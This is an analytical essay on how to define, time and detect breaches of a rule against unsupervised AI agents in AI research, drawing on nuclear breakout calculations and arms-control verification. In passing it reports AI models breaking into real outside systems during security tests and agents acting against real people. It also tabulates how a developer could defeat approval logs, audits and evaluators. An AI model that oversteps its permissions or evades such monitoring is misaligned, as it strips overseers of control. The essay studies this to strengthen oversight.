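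The harness is closer to the behaviour in question because it can contain the checkpoints at which a person must give approval, as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains. An inspector can also read its code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's code for potential impact and human oversight without running the agent, which is cheaper and safer than watching it act. Feng and colleagues object that code reveals little about how people and agents interact. An inspector can see that an approval prompt exists but not whether anyone reads it. The holder can also replace the harness.

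Permissions determine what an agent may do with its abilities. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil that run one level below what they could do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a person approves its consequential actions because a bad repair can corrupt other systems. The other could carry out tasks but only advises engineers, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Permissions can also limit harm without adding supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats high autonomy as tolerable if the agent can read outside systems but not alter them. But a company can easily raise or lower the permitted level without reassessing the agent's capability. Zheng and colleagues count this as a benefit, but anyone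 relying on the restraint would see it as a risk.

A limit on deployment covers what the agent does in a particular setting. This matters for HubSpot's business agents, which require approval for actions by default but can run in the background without it when they start automatically. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use the agents, and the customers cannot inspect the model. The drawback of such a limit is that the organisation running the deployment holds most of the evidence about it.

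Deployment is the best place to draw the line for a policy-only restraint, because the holder already has the model and the harness, and the rule concerns how the holder uses them. Permission settings and harness code are useful as evidence of that use.

### A substance and a relation

Boddy and Joseph compare their ceiling on agency to thresholds for nuclear material, but nuclear material is much easier to measure than agency. The 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 per cent. An inspector with access can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample and weigh the stockpile, and neither result depends on who ran the centrifuges or why.

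The NPT's promise not to make weapons is harder to check, because a plant that can serve a bomb programme can also serve a civil one. Governments dealt with this by setting up inspections of the material a weapon requires, since the amount of plutonium a state holds is harder to dispute than its purpose.

Human supervision has no such material. Suppose a research agent proposes the same change to a training program twice. On Monday a researcher studies the change, tests it and approves it. On Friday she is tired and clicks "approve" without reading. The model, the harness, the code and the log entry are identical, and only what the researcher did and understood differs. The line between supervised and autonomous work therefore depends on how a person engages with the machine, which leaves few traces for an outsider to examine.

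For the same reason, approval can become a formality without anyone breaking a rule. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in AI research. Agents produce more work than people can read, so other AI systems check it first and pass on a small selection. Reviewers then either approve work they have not understood or hand more of the reviewing to AI. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people see about one record in a million, or fewer.

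Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, conclude that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They apply this to a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which calls for "explicit human approval and assistance" whenever an AI system replicates or upgrades itself. A company could meet the approval requirement as worded by signing off without understanding what it approved.

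Managers have always approved work they could not have done themselves, but they can usually rely on an employee who understands the work and will answer for it. If agents did the work and nobody on the team can explain it, there is no such employee. Bodkin and colleagues therefore ask that, for each important aspect of the work, at least one of the people responsible understands it. This can be a different person for each aspect.

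### A worked definition

The rule "no unsupervised AI agents in AI research" omits almost everything an observer would need to identify a breach. The version below is one way to make it precise.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Covered system | Any AI model, released or not, in a harness that lets it take three or more actions without step-by-step instructions and change the developer's code, data, training runs or monitoring. Agents that work together count as one system. |
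| Covered act | Starting a training run above a set computing budget; changing how the developer trains its next model; deploying a model inside or outside the company; weakening the monitoring of agents. |
| Threshold | A single covered act is a breach unless a named human approved it beforehand and the people responsible can explain, without AI help, what it does, why they chose it and how it could fail. |
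| Exceptions | Experiments below the budget that do not affect the next model; emergency shutdowns, if a human reviews them within a day. |
| Evidence of a breach | A covered act with no earlier approval on record, or a team that cannot explain an act it approved. |

The test for a covered system, three actions and the power to make changes, comes from the criteria Staufer and colleagues used to select agents, and it avoids arguments over the word "agent". Unreleased models have to be included because developers use their newest models internally first, and rules that apply only on public release don't cover that use. Cooperating agents count together because a group can pursue a goal that none of its members could handle alone, as Zheng and colleagues observe of the drilling-data system.

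*The covered act.* The definition restricts decisions but not most research work. As of November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, so a ban on agents writing research code without close supervision would probably fail at once. According to Pistillo and colleagues, public sources indicate that people still make the consequential decisions. The four acts follow the examples they give, which makes the rule much narrower than the slogan suggests. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. That warning is a good reason to revise the list regularly, but a vague line is worse because its holder can always claim to be on the right side of it.

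Human approval alone would not be enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic reported that AI "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result, but the definition does not require those people to understand it.

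Bodkin and colleagues would test understanding with comprehension audits. An independent auditor selects a piece of work and questions the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer and don't have time beforehand to catch up on what they should already know. They need not explain the model's inner workings, which nobody fully understands, but they must know the design, the process and the main results. If they fail, any release that depends on the work stops until they fix the problem. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that already makes such understanding a condition of continuing.

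Auditors would check only a sample. If a share *f* of all work would fail and they choose *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance, but if one piece in twenty would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Audits are therefore good at exposing a general loss of understanding but poor at catching a single bad decision.

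Pistillo and colleagues list shutdowns among the decisions a company might reserve for people. The definition makes an exception for shutdowns because waiting for a person to decide can be harmful. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

An approval log can show that a signature is missing, but not that someone signed without careful review. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human approvers reject, much as US airport security projects images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. People who suspect a test take more care, so the results would probably overstate how careful the approvers usually are. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the gap between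 the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A growing gap or a poor score on planted proposals would be a warning sign, but not a breach under this definition, because neither identifies a particular prohibited act.

### Two borderline cases

In a recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little beyond setting the direction. Under the slogan, this could be judged a breach or not, since people directed the research but did not supervise its steps. The definition permits the project if the experiments stayed below the budget and did not affect the next model.

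Suppose the agents in such a project recommend a change to the next model's training data, and the lead researcher approves it after reading a summary by another agent. This is a covered act, and the log shows a human approval. It is still a breach unless someone on the team can explain why the change should work and what might go wrong. The company might not discover a breach until an auditor happens to choose that change, perhaps after training has finished.

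The other case shows a fault in the definition. A company gives its agents a standing allowance of computing power for small experiments. Over a month the agents run forty experiments that no person chose or approved. Each is below the budget, but together they use far more computing power than a single run that would need approval. Because none has yet affected the next model, they all fall under the exception. The company has therefore complied, even though its agents have run a major research programme on their own.

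The remedy is to apply the budget to all the computing power that agents spend on one line of research over a fixed period. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much computing power agents, including those that coordinate in groups, can allocate at their own discretion. These reports would supply part of the total. Someone would still have to decide which experiments belong to the same line of research. Unless the rule assigns that decision to an outsider, the company being restrained will make it.

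## Estimating how long a breach would take

Once a rule names the act that would break it, an observer can estimate how long the party bound by it would need to commit that act and benefit from it. Nuclear analysts have the most developed method. They work out how much enrichment a bomb requires, subtract what the state has already done, and divide the remainder by the capacity of its centrifuges. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and it shows how a state can do nearly all the enrichment for a bomb while keeping a promise not to build one.

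### Separative work

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called feed, and splits it into two streams. The product has a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the tails have a smaller one. Let *F*, *P* and *W* be the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and let *x* with the matching subscript be the share of uranium-235 in each. Nothing is lost, so *F* = *P* + *W*, and the uranium-235 must also balance. Together these give the feed needed per kilogram of product:

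*F*/*P* = (*x*ₚ − *x*ᵥᵥ) / (*x*ꜰ − *x*ᵥᵥ)

Weight alone does not measure the effort. A centrifuge filled with pure uranium-235 would run exactly as usual and separate nothing, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out, so the enrichment a machine achieves depends on its feed as well as its quality. In 1941 the physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this by assigning each mixture a value that depends only on its composition:

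V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

V measures how completely the two varieties of uranium are separated, so it is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Natural uranium, with 0.711 per cent uranium-235, has a value of 4.87 per kilogram. At 60 per cent the value is only 0.08, and at 90 per cent it is 1.76. Natural uranium has the highest value of the three because it is already more than 99 per cent uranium-238, even though the 60 per cent material is far more useful for a bomb.

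Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what entered it:

*S* = *P*·V(*x*ₚ) + *W*·V(*x*ᵥᵥ) − *F*·V(*x*ꜰ)

The result is in kilograms, which engineers call separative work units, or SWU. According to course notes from MIT, the measure is practical because in an ideal plant *S* is proportional to the volume of material flowing through the machines, and therefore to the energy and equipment required. Analysts can rate a plant in SWU per year and divide the SWU a task requires by that rate to get the time it would take.

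### The work behind one bomb

The IAEA bases its inspections on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, meaning 20 per cent or more, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which allows for losses in manufacturing. At 90 per cent enrichment, that is 27.8 kilograms of uranium in total.

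Suppose a plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the tails. Each kilogram of 90 per cent product then needs 218 kilograms of feed and leaves 217 kilograms of tails. The formula adds the product and tails terms and subtracts the feed term, so the work is 1.76 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

If the plant starts from 60 per cent material and leaves tails at 20 per cent, a kilogram of product needs only 1.75 kilograms of feed, and the work is 1.76 + 0.62 − 0.14, or about 2.2 SWU.

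The table gives the same calculation for a full significant quantity. The last column assumes one cascade, a linked group of centrifuges, with a capacity of 912 SWU a year. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) derives that capacity from IAEA data on Iranian cascades of 175 advanced centrifuges.

| Starting material | Tails | Uranium needed | SWU per kg of product | SWU for one significant quantity | Time on one cascade |
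|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 193 | 5,360 | 5.9 years |
| Reactor fuel, 5% | 0.3% | 530 kg | 56 | 1,540 | 20 months |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 kg | 4.5 | 126 | 50 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 2.2 | 62 | 25 days |

This pattern arises because most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 from tonnes of natural uranium. By 60 per cent enrichment, only a few dozen kilograms are left to process, as the column of weights shows. A state in a hurry can shorten the last stage further by wasting material. If it leaves tails at 20 per cent enrichment, it uses seven more kilograms of its 60 per cent stock but finishes in half the time.

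By the 5 per cent stage, 71 per cent of the work is done, which matches Carlson's estimate. Goldston calculates that Iran had spent about 55,330 SWU on its 60 per cent stockpile before the June 2025 war and needed only 564 more to bring all of it to 90 per cent, so 99 per cent of the work was complete. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gets 97 per cent for the same stockpile because he assumes a purer product (93 per cent) and less uranium-235 left in the tails, both of which take more work.

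A state can therefore do most of the enrichment work before it breaks a rule against building weapons. Neither reactor fuel nor 60 per cent uranium is a weapon, so the state can accumulate both unless a separate agreement limits them. The time it would need to break out can fall from years to weeks while it complies fully. Anyone relying on such a rule has to measure how much of the enrichment work the state has already done.

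### From material to a usable weapon

Once a state has enriched uranium gas, it has to turn the gas into metal parts, which the IAEA estimates takes one to three weeks. That estimate assumes that the factory exists, that its staff have practised with substitute materials, and that all the non-nuclear parts are built and tested. It leaves out transport and final assembly. The IAEA uses the figure to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to notice missing material, so it makes sense to keep it deliberately short. It would be misleading as a prediction for a state that had made none of these preparations.

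The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) separates the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from the time it would need for the remaining steps to a weapon. In 2015, American agencies estimated that the remaining steps would take a year, and Iran's agreement with the major powers was designed to keep the enrichment time at a year or more. The agencies assumed that Iran could do both in parallel, so the total was about one year, not two. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran needed "probably less than one week" for the enrichment. The total had hardly changed, because the remaining steps would still take about a year, according to a State Department official's estimate in 2022.

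Published estimates differ partly because they measure the time to different endpoints. The State Department's figure was for the fastest reasonable route to a testable device, allowing for gaps in Iran's knowledge. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to make an actual weapon, but he didn't explain his assumptions. Zimmt, in *The Second Imposed War*, judges that Iran was probably a few months from an initial military capability before the 2025 war, and that a fully operational force with warheads on missiles would take longer. Holdren reports respectable estimates for making the weapon ranging from a month to a year.

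Another disagreement is about what counts as bomb material. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, stresses that uranium enriched to 60 per cent is already usable in a weapon. Holdren agrees, but notes that a simple design would need about four times as much uranium to match the explosive power of one using 93 per cent material, and would be too heavy for a missile. If a crude bomb is enough for a state that holds that stockpile, its time to material is zero and the last two rows of the table no longer matter.

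Analysts also assume different amounts of uranium per bomb. Goldston uses the IAEA's significant quantity and calculates that Iran's stockpile is enough for nine weapons. Holdren assumes 20 to 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent per weapon and gets 11 to 14.

Even the number of centrifuges affects the estimate less than it seems to. Holdren puts Iran's total capacity before the 2025 strikes at 60,000 SWU a year or more, and at that rate the 62 SWU in the last row of the table would take about nine hours. American agencies nevertheless estimated up to a week, most of which must have been for tasks the formula ignores, presumably including reconnecting the machines and moving material between them.

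### The steps of an AI breach

AI autonomy has no unit like the SWU, so an estimate has to list the steps and how long each would take. Autonomous weapons show why the steps need to be separate. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a treaty that would ban weapons from deciding on their own to fire but allow "semi-autonomous" ones. A semi-autonomous weapon might already find, track and rank targets, then attack once a person gives the signal. They wrote that making it fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Even a remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software.

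They also argued that an autonomous weapon would probably need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control to be effective in battle. A government could flip the switch in a second and still have a weapon it could not trust. The same distinction between turning on autonomy and being able to trust it applies to a company's AI agents.

| Step | Fastest case | What would make it slower |
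|---|---|---|
| Decision | One manager gives an order and staff act within the hour | Several people must agree, or staff object |
| Permissions or harness | Seconds, if the setting exists | Days or weeks, if engineers must build or adapt a harness |
| Further training | None, if the model already works well alone | Weeks or months, if it does not |
| Testing | None, if the holder has already tested or accepts the risk | Weeks, if a failure would be expensive |
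| Computing power | Hours, if the holder moves machines from other work | Four months to a year, if it needs a new data centre |
| Use at scale | Hours, for a single decisive act | Months or years, if the benefit builds up gradually |

Only the data-centre figures in the table come from records of actual projects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI for both figures, which are about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far and twelve months for the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale. The other times are rough judgements, although recent research helps with estimating the harness, training and testing steps.

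### How much the harness matters

If a capable model worked well only in an elaborate harness, a holder switching from supervised to unsupervised work might face months of engineering. Liu and Han (2026) tested how much performance depends on the harness in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for the agent to repair, and also repeated runs unchanged. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line as a tool and does not manage its memory.

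On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same one, a median of 13 per cent. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 37 tasks in the minimal harness, 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set of easier tasks, the average scores of four models differed by 0.2 percentage points between Claude Code and the minimal harness. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led the minimal harness by 14 with another.

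*BankerToolBench* (2026) also found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work but a large effect on running time. Its testing software lets a user swap the harness by editing one configuration entry.

Other studies report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 11 to 15 points from independent monitoring of SWE-bench, and 34 to 48 points in one comparison on a smaller version of it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On a set of hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 57 per cent in one harness and 30 per cent in another, while GPT-6 Astra scored higher in the second harness than in the first.

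Most of the causes Li and colleagues found are mundane. One harness set no time limit on commands, so a hung command could block the agent indefinitely. Another stopped the agent after repeated identical errors, which ended 48 runs by a single model that kept leaving out part of an editing command. Liu and Han cite an even plainer case from earlier work, where a harness scored 19 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73 per cent with a full one. Engineers can find and fix such faults without improving the model, so a low score in one harness is weak evidence that a breach would take a long time.

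Stronger models may also depend less on the harness. In the results gathered by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the older GPT-4o scored between 23 and 39 per cent depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73 and 78. *Harness-Bench* (2026) also found, on one of its task sets, that models with higher average scores tended to vary less across harnesses. But the 27-point gap for Claude Opus 5 suggests that this may not hold on the hardest work.

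A small group can also build a new harness. Li and colleagues, at a university in Singapore, assembled a coding agent from the public components of a framework that had no ready-made agent of that kind. They used it with five models without tuning it for any of them, and it got the best score in six of the fifteen model-benchmark pairings. The developers of popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, according to work that Liu and Han cite. For a holder whose model is already good, a reasonable estimate for this step is days or weeks, or seconds if the existing harness has the right setting.

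### Training and testing can come first

A harness cannot give a model skills it lacks. Reid and colleagues attribute much of current agents' ability to training in multi-step planning and tool use. A developer whose model hasn't had that training would need longer to breach the policy, but its model also doesn't yet have the capability that a policy-only restraint is meant to hold back.

Training can still matter when the holder switches harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A developer avoids this loss if it only turns off approval prompts, because it keeps the harness its model was trained with. It might need to retrain if it has to replace the harness, perhaps because an outside supplier controls the prompts.

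Testing can also happen before any breach. Benchmark agents routinely work without anyone approving each step, for up to eight hours in the hardest set of tasks that Li and colleagues used. A developer can therefore learn how well its model performs alone while still requiring human approval for everything that matters. This is the closest AI equivalent to enriching uranium to 60 per cent, because the developer follows the rule while reducing the work that would remain if it decided to break it. Some testing would still remain, since Li and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent took its own check as proof that the job was done.

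### When breakout takes no time

For a state seeking nuclear weapons, breakout time and time to advantage are usually similar. The first bomb changes how other governments behave, and Goldston notes that one successful test, with material for eight more weapons in reserve, would be a formidable deterrent. Estimating when the first bomb could be ready therefore gives a fair idea of when it would be too late for others to act.

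With AI autonomy, the time it takes to break a policy can be very different from the time it takes to gain an advantage by breaking it. A user can turn off approval prompts almost instantly, yet may have gained almost nothing on the first day of unsupervised work. The time to advantage is therefore the more useful estimate.

How soon a breach would give a country a decisive advantage depends on what kind of lead matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of an agreement between rival countries to pause AI development, treats a temporary lead in capability as valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it before either side reached a much more advanced level of AI. If only being first to that level mattered, a breach by the country behind would not be decisive in the model, even if it quickly produced a temporary lead.

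A single act could also be decisive very quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which devices built into AI chips would check compliance almost continuously. A violator could then gain only from an action it could complete extremely fast, perhaps in hours. The paper takes this as a reason to think such agreements could be stable, but they would not be stable where such a fast action was possible. The estimate for a rule on research agents, whose benefits accumulate over months, therefore needs to differ from the estimate for a rule on agents that could do irreversible damage in an afternoon.

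### An illustrative calculation

Suppose several AI developers of equal strength follow a rule that a person must approve every large training run and every change to how they train the next model. One of them secretly drops the rule. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not forecasts.

Let *B* be the breakout time in months. Let *s* be the violator's speed of research relative to the others once its agents work unsupervised, so that *s* = 1.3 means 30 per cent faster. Let *L* be the lead that the others could no longer undo, measured in months of their own progress. After *t* months of unsupervised work, the violator has made *s* × *t* months of progress and the others *t*, so its lead is (*s* − 1) × *t*. Setting this equal to *L* and adding the preparation gives the time to advantage:

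*T* = *B* + *L* / (*s* − 1)

The shortest case for *B* is a few hours, which rounds to zero. The longest is sixty days, with the steps taken one after another: three days to communicate the decision, a week to adapt the harness, thirty days of training, two weeks of testing and six days to move computing power. The middle values are half a month for *B*, six months for *L* and 1.3 for *s*, which give a time to advantage of 20.5 months. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

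| Input | Range | Time to advantage | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, *B* | 0 to 2 months | 20 to 22 months | 2 months |
| Lead needed, *L* | 3 to 12 months | 10.5 to 40.5 months | 30 months |
| Relative speed, *s* | 1.1 to 2 | 6.5 to 60.5 months | 54 months |

The result depends mostly on the speed of unsupervised research. Whether the developer needs an hour or two months to switch modes makes little difference. Having to build a data centre first would add four to twelve months, which is substantial but less than the uncertainty from either of the other inputs. An analyst with limited time should therefore study how much requiring human approval slows research, and how large a lead would have to be to become permanent, before refining the estimate of how quickly engineers can change a harness.

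The formula assumes a constant speed advantage, but the advantage could grow if better models also make the agents better researchers. Suppose the violator works 30 per cent faster for the first six months and 60 per cent faster afterwards. Its lead is 1.8 months after the first six months, and gaining the remaining 4.2 months takes another seven, so the time to advantage falls from 20.5 months to 13.5. The time to advantage could also rise, because a shortage of computing power may limit research even when nobody has to wait for approval.

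### Errors that distort the estimate

A common mistake is to report the fastest step as the whole path. "Iran is a week from a bomb" leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon. Similarly, "anyone can make an agent autonomous in a second" covers changing the setting but not gaining any benefit from it. The opposite mistake is to add up the times of steps that can run side by side. If a developer trains its model while other staff move the computing power, only the longer of those two jobs counts toward the total.

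The shortest time in the AI example, three months, is a worst case that assumes no preparation, the smallest decisive lead and the greatest speed, all at once. Planners can reasonably use that figure to decide how fast a response must be, but it doesn't show how likely a breach is or how quickly a real violator would move. Zimmt observes that Iran for years chose gradual, safer progress over the fastest possible route, and a company might do the same to avoid an accident.

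An estimate can be correct for one route to a breach but miss a more likely one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year breakout time behind the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement assumed Iran would use its declared plants, although American agencies thought it more likely to use secret ones. In 2021 a State Department official described breakout time as "a useful metric" for quantifying American negotiating goals, a narrower purpose than measuring everything Iran could do. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to estimate how long a breach would take through a company's commercial product when its staff could run the same model in an internal harness.

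Estimates also go out of date, even when nobody has broken a rule. After Iran gained experience with advanced centrifuges, American officials thought that a full return to the 2015 limits would no longer restore the one-year margin. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the capacity for a secret advance grows as countries install more computing power, while the visible gap between their models stays the same. A new model, a large purchase of chips or a successful test of unsupervised work is therefore a reason to redo the estimate, even if the rule has not changed.

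## Judging whether a breach would be seen

A breach that takes months to yield an advantage gives others time to respond only if they find out about it. Their chances of finding out depend on how closely the forbidden activity resembles the permitted one, and on how much the holder would have to reveal to show the difference. Arms control negotiators have long struggled with both problems.

### Distinguishability and integration

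Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the difference to two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. It is high when the two look different, come from different production lines, operate in different places, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how deeply a technology reaches into the economy and the armed forces. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

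Low distinguishability means outsiders must see more to be confident that nobody is cheating. High integration means inspectors checking one thing can learn about many others, such as weak points in unrelated weapons or a company's trade secrets.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Long-range missiles after 1970 | The superpowers agreed limits and could choose among several ways of checking them |
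| Low | Low | Nuclear technology | States accepted intrusive inspections under the NPT |
| High | High | Warships | Treaties in 1922 and 1930 limited fleets without any inspectors |
| Low | High | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970 | Three rounds of talks failed |

States could tolerate nuclear inspections because inspecting a civil nuclear plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. Warships needed no inspectors because their heavy guns and armour made them easy to recognise from outside. Where a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and it is highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which states reject almost every agreement.

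Two researchers tested this theory on the 24 technologies that, in their judgment, states had used as weapons or weapon platforms in modern times. Some technologies changed category over the years, which produced 29 cases. For each case, the researchers used historical sources to grade both properties as high or low, then examined what negotiators had tried and why it succeeded or failed. They rated 23 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. However, the same two people graded both the properties and the outcomes.

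The most persuasive cases are those in which a technology changed category. In 1964 the United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space launch centres to verify a freeze on missiles, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets for missiles and space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military rockets stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries reached an agreement.

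A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the disclosures required for inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

### The security cost of transparency

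Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put this conflict into a mathematical model. One state may secretly arm while another watches. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and success is obvious to everyone. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The chance that a breach comes to light in a given period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out the discount for future gains, the arming state keeps to the agreement if

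[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the reward it would lose by being caught, *G* is what it would gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least a third of the failed attempts. If a faster effort doubles that chance, with everything else unchanged, monitoring must catch at least 88 per cent of them.

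In the model, two states could always agree if monitoring had no side effects, because the arming state could become more transparent until τ was high enough. But transparency may also help the monitoring state attack or win an arms race. An agreement is therefore possible only if exposing cheating requires no more transparency than the arming state can safely allow.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes were continuing. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden such work before, so they would have expected to find no evidence even if the programmes were continuing. A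 refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of a breach.

Better monitoring technology does not necessarily ease the conflict between verification and confidentiality. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), software that can detect a forbidden training run can also be used to learn other things from the same data. Routine compliance reports might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's supply of computing power is. A laboratory or country that fears this will release less data, and the resulting uncertainty gives others a reason to demand more.

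### Where autonomous AI falls

By all four tests of distinguishability, unsupervised use of AI is very hard to tell from supervised use. The same model runs on the same chips in the same building, developers build both kinds of agent in the same way, and switching can take seconds. Measurements such as power draw may distinguish training a model from using it, but they are too coarse to distinguish one type of use from another (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Counting data centres can limit how much computing a holder has, but it does not show whether a person approved what the agents did there.

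Integration is also high, because the same cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control its military use to face insurmountable problems.

That forecast goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, and they describe AI as one such enabling technology. They also studied rival states, whereas a regulator inspecting a company in its own country may see trade secrets but is not looking for bombing targets. Distinguishability can also change, as it did for rockets. For example, an AI developer could route every large training run through one system reserved for approved runs, so that a run started anywhere else would be suspicious.

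Vaynman and Volpe also suggest avoiding the dead zone by restricting behaviour and watching for its effects, instead of limiting a capability. But others can then respond only once the damage has begun. That may be acceptable for a rule on research agents, but much less so where the harm would be quick and irreversible.

### Six sources of evidence

The methods below could help to separate supervised from unsupervised use. The times are rough judgements.

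| Method | What it could show | How soon | How a holder could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission and approval logs | Whether someone approved each restricted act | Minutes, if anyone is reading them | Edit the log, or use a harness that does not write to it |
| Tamper-evident records | Whether anyone has changed a log since a given time | At the next check, perhaps months later | Record false information from the start, or leave acts out |
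| On-site audit | Whether settings, machines and staff accounts agree with the log | At the next visit | Restore the settings beforehand and coach the staff |
| Whistleblowers | Secret orders and work outside the logged systems | Days to years | Use a small, loyal team and watch it closely |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, messages and plans | Unpredictable, often years | Tell few people and plant misleading signs |
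| Evaluators inside the developer | How people and agents work from day to day | Days or weeks, with live access | Keep them away from the relevant system, or end their access |

Even with a complete log, a breach goes unseen until someone checks the right part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, by which time the company had held the record for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using simple signs of internet access to pick out 9.2 million for an AI model to review,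 and found nothing else as serious.

These were containment failures rather than broken approval rules, but finding an unapproved act in a log would involve the same delay. The case also suggests that an outside evaluator can speed up detection just by asking for records. Live monitoring could shorten the delay further. After agents acted against real people during one of its riskiest tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made live monitoring one of three conditions for resuming those tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

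On-site auditors can compare a log with the machines it describes and interview staff separately. Employees may agree on a false story, but Baker and colleagues think they could struggle to tell it convincingly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, whereas many methods based on special hardware still need research. However, audits require access, which a holder can withdraw, as Iran has done.

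*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) says that employees and contractors are likely to notice many AI risks before any auditor or regulator does. European Union law requires confidential reporting channels and protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues also propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer could not easily block that contact.

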